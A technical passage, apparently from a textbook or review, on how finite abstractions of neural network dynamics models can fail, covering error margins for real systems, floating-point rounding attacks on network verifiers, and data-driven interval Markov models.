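A grid would need far too many cells for a language model. GPT-2 small represents each token, a word or part of a word, by 768 numbers inside the network, and splitting each number's range in half would already give about 10²³¹ cells. The model is already finite in another sense, because its next token depends on at most the last 1,024 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,257. But that allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different texts, so a usable finite model would have to group them into cells and bound the network's output on each group. The Markov chains that Bao and colleagues matched to small transformers summarise predictions on sampled inputs but give no guarantee for other inputs.

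## When the guarantee stops at the network

The soundness proof covers every trajectory of the network map Φ if Φ is computed with exact real numbers. Engineers usually want to know about a different system, such as the machine whose motion the network has learned or the program that runs the network with rounded numbers. Either can take a step that is missing from the transition graph.

### From the network to the real system

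Suppose f is the real rule of motion, and we have proved that Φ(x) and f(x) differ by at most ε in every coordinate for every state x in the region. We can then make the graph sound for f by extending each enclosure by ε in every direction before finding the cells it meets. If x lies in cell i, Φ(x) lies in that cell's original enclosure, so f(x) lies in the extended one. The rest of the soundness proof stays the same. The margin of 0.04 in the earlier Morse graph example had the same purpose.

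For example, the tent map sends the cell [0.3, 0.35] to [0.6, 0.7]. If the partition has borders at 0.5, 0.71 and 0.9, the network's graph has one edge from this cell, to [0.5, 0.71]. With ε = 0.02, the real system could send 0.35 to 0.715, which is in the next cell. The extended enclosure, [0.58, 0.72], crosses the border at 0.71 and so adds the missing edge.

Yang and colleagues instead use ε to certify must-edges of the real system. Their Proposition 1 certifies the transition from cell i to cell j if the enclosure for cell i lies inside cell j, at least ε from cell j's border. The example fails this test with ε = 0.02, because 0.7 is only 0.01 from the border. It passes with ε = 0.005, so the real system also sends every state in the cell to [0.5, 0.71].

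It doesn't help with cells that fail the test. Yang and colleagues' program draws edges from the network's own enclosures without extending them, so for ε = 0.02 the edge to the next cell would still be missing. No partition of the tent map's domain into two or more cells passes the test in every cell, because the image of the cell that contains 0 always reaches into a second cell.

Extending the enclosures makes the graph less precise in the same way as an excess of ε, and smaller cells don't reduce this error.

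The harder problem is finding ε. Recorded data show the network's error only at the recorded states. Suppose this error is at most δ, every state is within r of a recorded one, and the network and the real system have Lipschitz constants L and K. Between a recorded state and a state at distance r, the two outputs can drift apart by at most (L + K)r, so

ε = δ + (L + K)r

is a valid bound. With L = K = 2 and δ = 0.004, reaching ε = 0.02 requires r = 0.004. That takes 125 evenly spaced samples on [0, 1], but almost four trillion in six coordinates. At a state 0.3 away from the nearest sample, the bound is 1.2, which is more than the length of the whole interval.

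The formula also needs K, but no finite set of recordings can prove its value, because the real system could do anything between the recorded states. Samari and colleagues write that the mismatch between a learned model and the true system is still hard to quantify, and that methods for learning nonlinear models have notable limitations.

For the handwriting networks, Yang and colleagues cite their earlier paper for ε but report no value, so their verdicts apply to the trained networks, not to the people whose writing the networks imitate. The working zone can also include large areas that no pen stroke crossed. A separate ε for each cell would help, since the soundness proof needs the bound to hold only within that cell. Cells near the strokes could then have small margins, even though remote cells would have large ones.

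### Rounding in the deployed network

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds the result of each operation. This format can change a network's long-run behaviour even when the operations introduce no rounding errors. For example, the computed run of the tent map from 0.3 ended at 0. Runs from every number in [0, 1] that the computer can store also end at 0, because each number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and each step halves the denominator. The transition graph still includes these runs, but the Ulam chain wrongly predicts that they all spend equal time in each third.

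When a network's operations round their results, a proof about its outputs can also be false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programs. It had proved that small changes to certain images would not alter how a network classified them. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove this. They then used the verifier to find a changed image that almost altered the classification, and tried tiny random variations of it on five implementations of the network. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the implementation classified differently, although the verifier had proved this impossible. One implementation, which uses the fast Winograd method for convolutions, accounted for 32 of the 82.

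CROWN proved robustness for 29 of 32 original images of handwritten digits but for none of the darkened ones, so this attack did not produce a false proof. Its bounds were loose enough to cover the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard had to construct a special network to get a false proof from CROWN. In a finite model, the exact methods that remove spurious edges are therefore also the most likely to remove a real edge because of rounding.

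*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that the darkened images were not in the original test data, and it also reports false guarantees for unaltered test images.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a network built to cause a much larger error. One of its neurons adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω, and 1. The correct sum is 1, but a computer that adds 1 to ω first can lose the 1 in rounding and get 0. The deployed network added the 1 last and got the correct result, while MIPVerify's solver behaved as if the neuron always gave 0.

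They used this neuron as a hidden switch in a network that classifies handwritten digits. If the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifted its answer by one digit. MIPVerify reported that small changes could cause errors for 4.38 per cent of the test images, the same as without the switch, but the correct figure was 100 per cent. In a network map, such a switch could hide a transition to any cell.

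As a defence, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. The network's accuracy stayed the same, but the two huge numbers no longer cancelled. About half of such changes turn the switch off permanently. In a network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3 per cent of the test images. The defence works only against this attack, and the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

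The verifier's arithmetic can also be correct while the deployed network's is not. The table shows the same sum computed in two orders in double precision, with ω = 2⁵⁴.

| Order | Ordinary rounding | Outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (ω − ω) + 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |
| (ω + 1) − ω | 0 | [0, 4] |

Outward rounding rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the enclosure always contains the exact result. This protects against the verifier's own rounding errors. But if the verifier uses the first order and the deployed network uses the second, the enclosure [1, 1] does not contain the actual output of 0. A malicious designer could use this neuron as a switch that works only on certain machines. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't detect the switch, because the network is safe under exact arithmetic.

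To cover the deployed network, the enclosure has to allow for every order of operations the computer might use. For a sum of n products, a standard bound on the rounding error is roughly n·u·S, where S is the sum of the products' absolute values and u is the largest relative error of one operation. In single precision, u is about 6·10⁻⁸, so the bound for 100 products with S = 10 is about 0.00006. A program can extend the neuron's range by this amount and continue to the next layer.

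This bound holds for ordinary sums of products in any order, but methods such as Winograd perform different operations. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations they cover. They also warn that verifying a slightly larger set of inputs than necessary gives no guarantee. Another solution they describe restricts weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes, so the exact sums are also multiples of a known step. If the rounding error is less than half this step, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact result on every machine.

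Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, analyses the network with exact arithmetic, then adds a proven bound on the rounding error, much as we added ε for the real system. In three normally trained image networks, Murray found false guarantees only for input changes of about 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶, and none at the usual, much larger sizes. But when Murray added a million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output, 24 of 9,549 guarantees were false, although the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent.

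A normally trained network therefore usually needs only a tiny margin for rounding, but a program has to compute the margin to confirm this. Accounting for rounding can also make a verifier much less useful. Murray found that in single precision, the verifier GPUPoly lost most of its guarantees on most of the tested networks this way. The new method avoided such losses and took milliseconds per input. It doesn't yet cover activations such as tanh, whose own computation introduces rounding.

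Checking the deployed program's code directly would make a separate model of its arithmetic unnecessary, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic setting, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC gave no incorrect answers, but it solved only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

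### Bounds learned from samples

Engineers can avoid the error of a learned network by building the finite model directly from recordings of the real system. The guarantee then depends on which samples they happened to collect. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, build interval Markov models this way. They need recorded steps of the noisy system and an upper bound L on its Lipschitz constant. To bound the probability of moving from cell i to cell j, their program does the following:

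1. Take all recorded steps that start in cell i.
2. Draw a ball around each recorded next state. Its radius is L times the distance from the step's starting state to the farthest point of the cell.
3. Count the balls that lie inside cell j and the balls that touch it.
4. Use the first count for a lower bound on the probability and the second for an upper bound, with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating proportions.

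With the same noise, any other state in cell i would have moved into the ball. If the system has control inputs, the radius also allows for differences between inputs.

In the earlier example of the noisy tent map, the probability of moving from [0.2, 0.3] to [0.5, 0.7] lies between 0.157 and 0.683. A recorded step from 0.24 to 0.52 has a ball of radius 2 · 0.06 = 0.12, which covers [0.4, 0.64], so it overlaps the target but doesn't fit inside. Every ball has a radius of at least 0.1 and the target is only 0.2 wide, so almost no ball fits. Even with unlimited samples spread evenly over the cell, the method gives a wider interval, from 0 to 0.90.

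More samples remove only the statistical part of the error. To reduce the rest, the program can divide the cell into smaller parts, called voxels, compute bounds for each part, and use the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for the whole cell. With two voxels, the interval in the example narrows to [0.07, 0.87]. The voxels don't become states, so the finite model stays the same size.

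Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, using 144 cells and 200 million recorded steps. The model was too imprecise to guarantee anything without voxels, but with nine voxels per cell it gave useful guarantees and took 72 minutes to build.

Such a guarantee involves two probabilities. For example, we might have 95 per cent confidence that the car reaches its goal with probability at least 0.8. The 0.8 accounts for noise during the drive, while the 95 per cent accounts for sampling, since at most 5 per cent of data sets would lead to a false guarantee. If an unlucky data set has made the guarantee false, driving the car again with the same controller doesn't correct it.

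To reach 95 per cent for the whole model, Nazeri and colleagues allow each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000. The model has 8,199 transitions, so the total is less than 5 per cent. However, this calculation leaves out two sources of error. For each action, the program compares 121 control inputs and picks the one with the best bounds, which introduces the same bias as the choice of commands for the quadcopter. The model also seems to omit some transitions. With about 1,300 samples per voxel and input, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.01 even for a cell that no ball touches. Each action should therefore have 145 possible next states, including the outside state, but the model has about ten. The noise in the test is Gaussian, so the missing transitions are possible, although many are extremely unlikely.

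A simple solution to both problems would be to keep all transitions and divide the 5 per cent among all 23 million combinations of voxel, input and next state. This would make the statistical part of the margins only about a third wider, but the model would have many more transitions.

The balls can also create unobserved transitions. If every recorded step from a cell ends in [0.5, 0.6] but some balls extend past 0.6, the model must allow a transition to the next cell, with a lower probability bound of 0. That transition may be spurious, or real but absent from the samples. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call a model with such intervals unstable. In a stable model, every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above 0.

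The difference matters most when the number of steps is unlimited. Suppose that at each step a system either reaches its goal or stays where it is, and an adversary chooses the probability of reaching the goal from between 0.001 and 0.1. The system then eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, whatever the adversary chooses. If the lower bound is 0, the adversary can choose 0 every time, and the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal is 0.

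In a stable model, a program can determine from the graph alone whether success is certain or impossible, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, but in an unstable model the adversary can remove transitions, so the program has to solve a game against it. Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms on stable models with up to 14.9 million transitions. Those models came from a method for linear systems with known dynamics, where enough samples can keep the lower bounds above zero. For unknown nonlinear systems, deleting every transition with a lower bound of 0 would also make the model stable, but it could remove real transitions that the samples missed.
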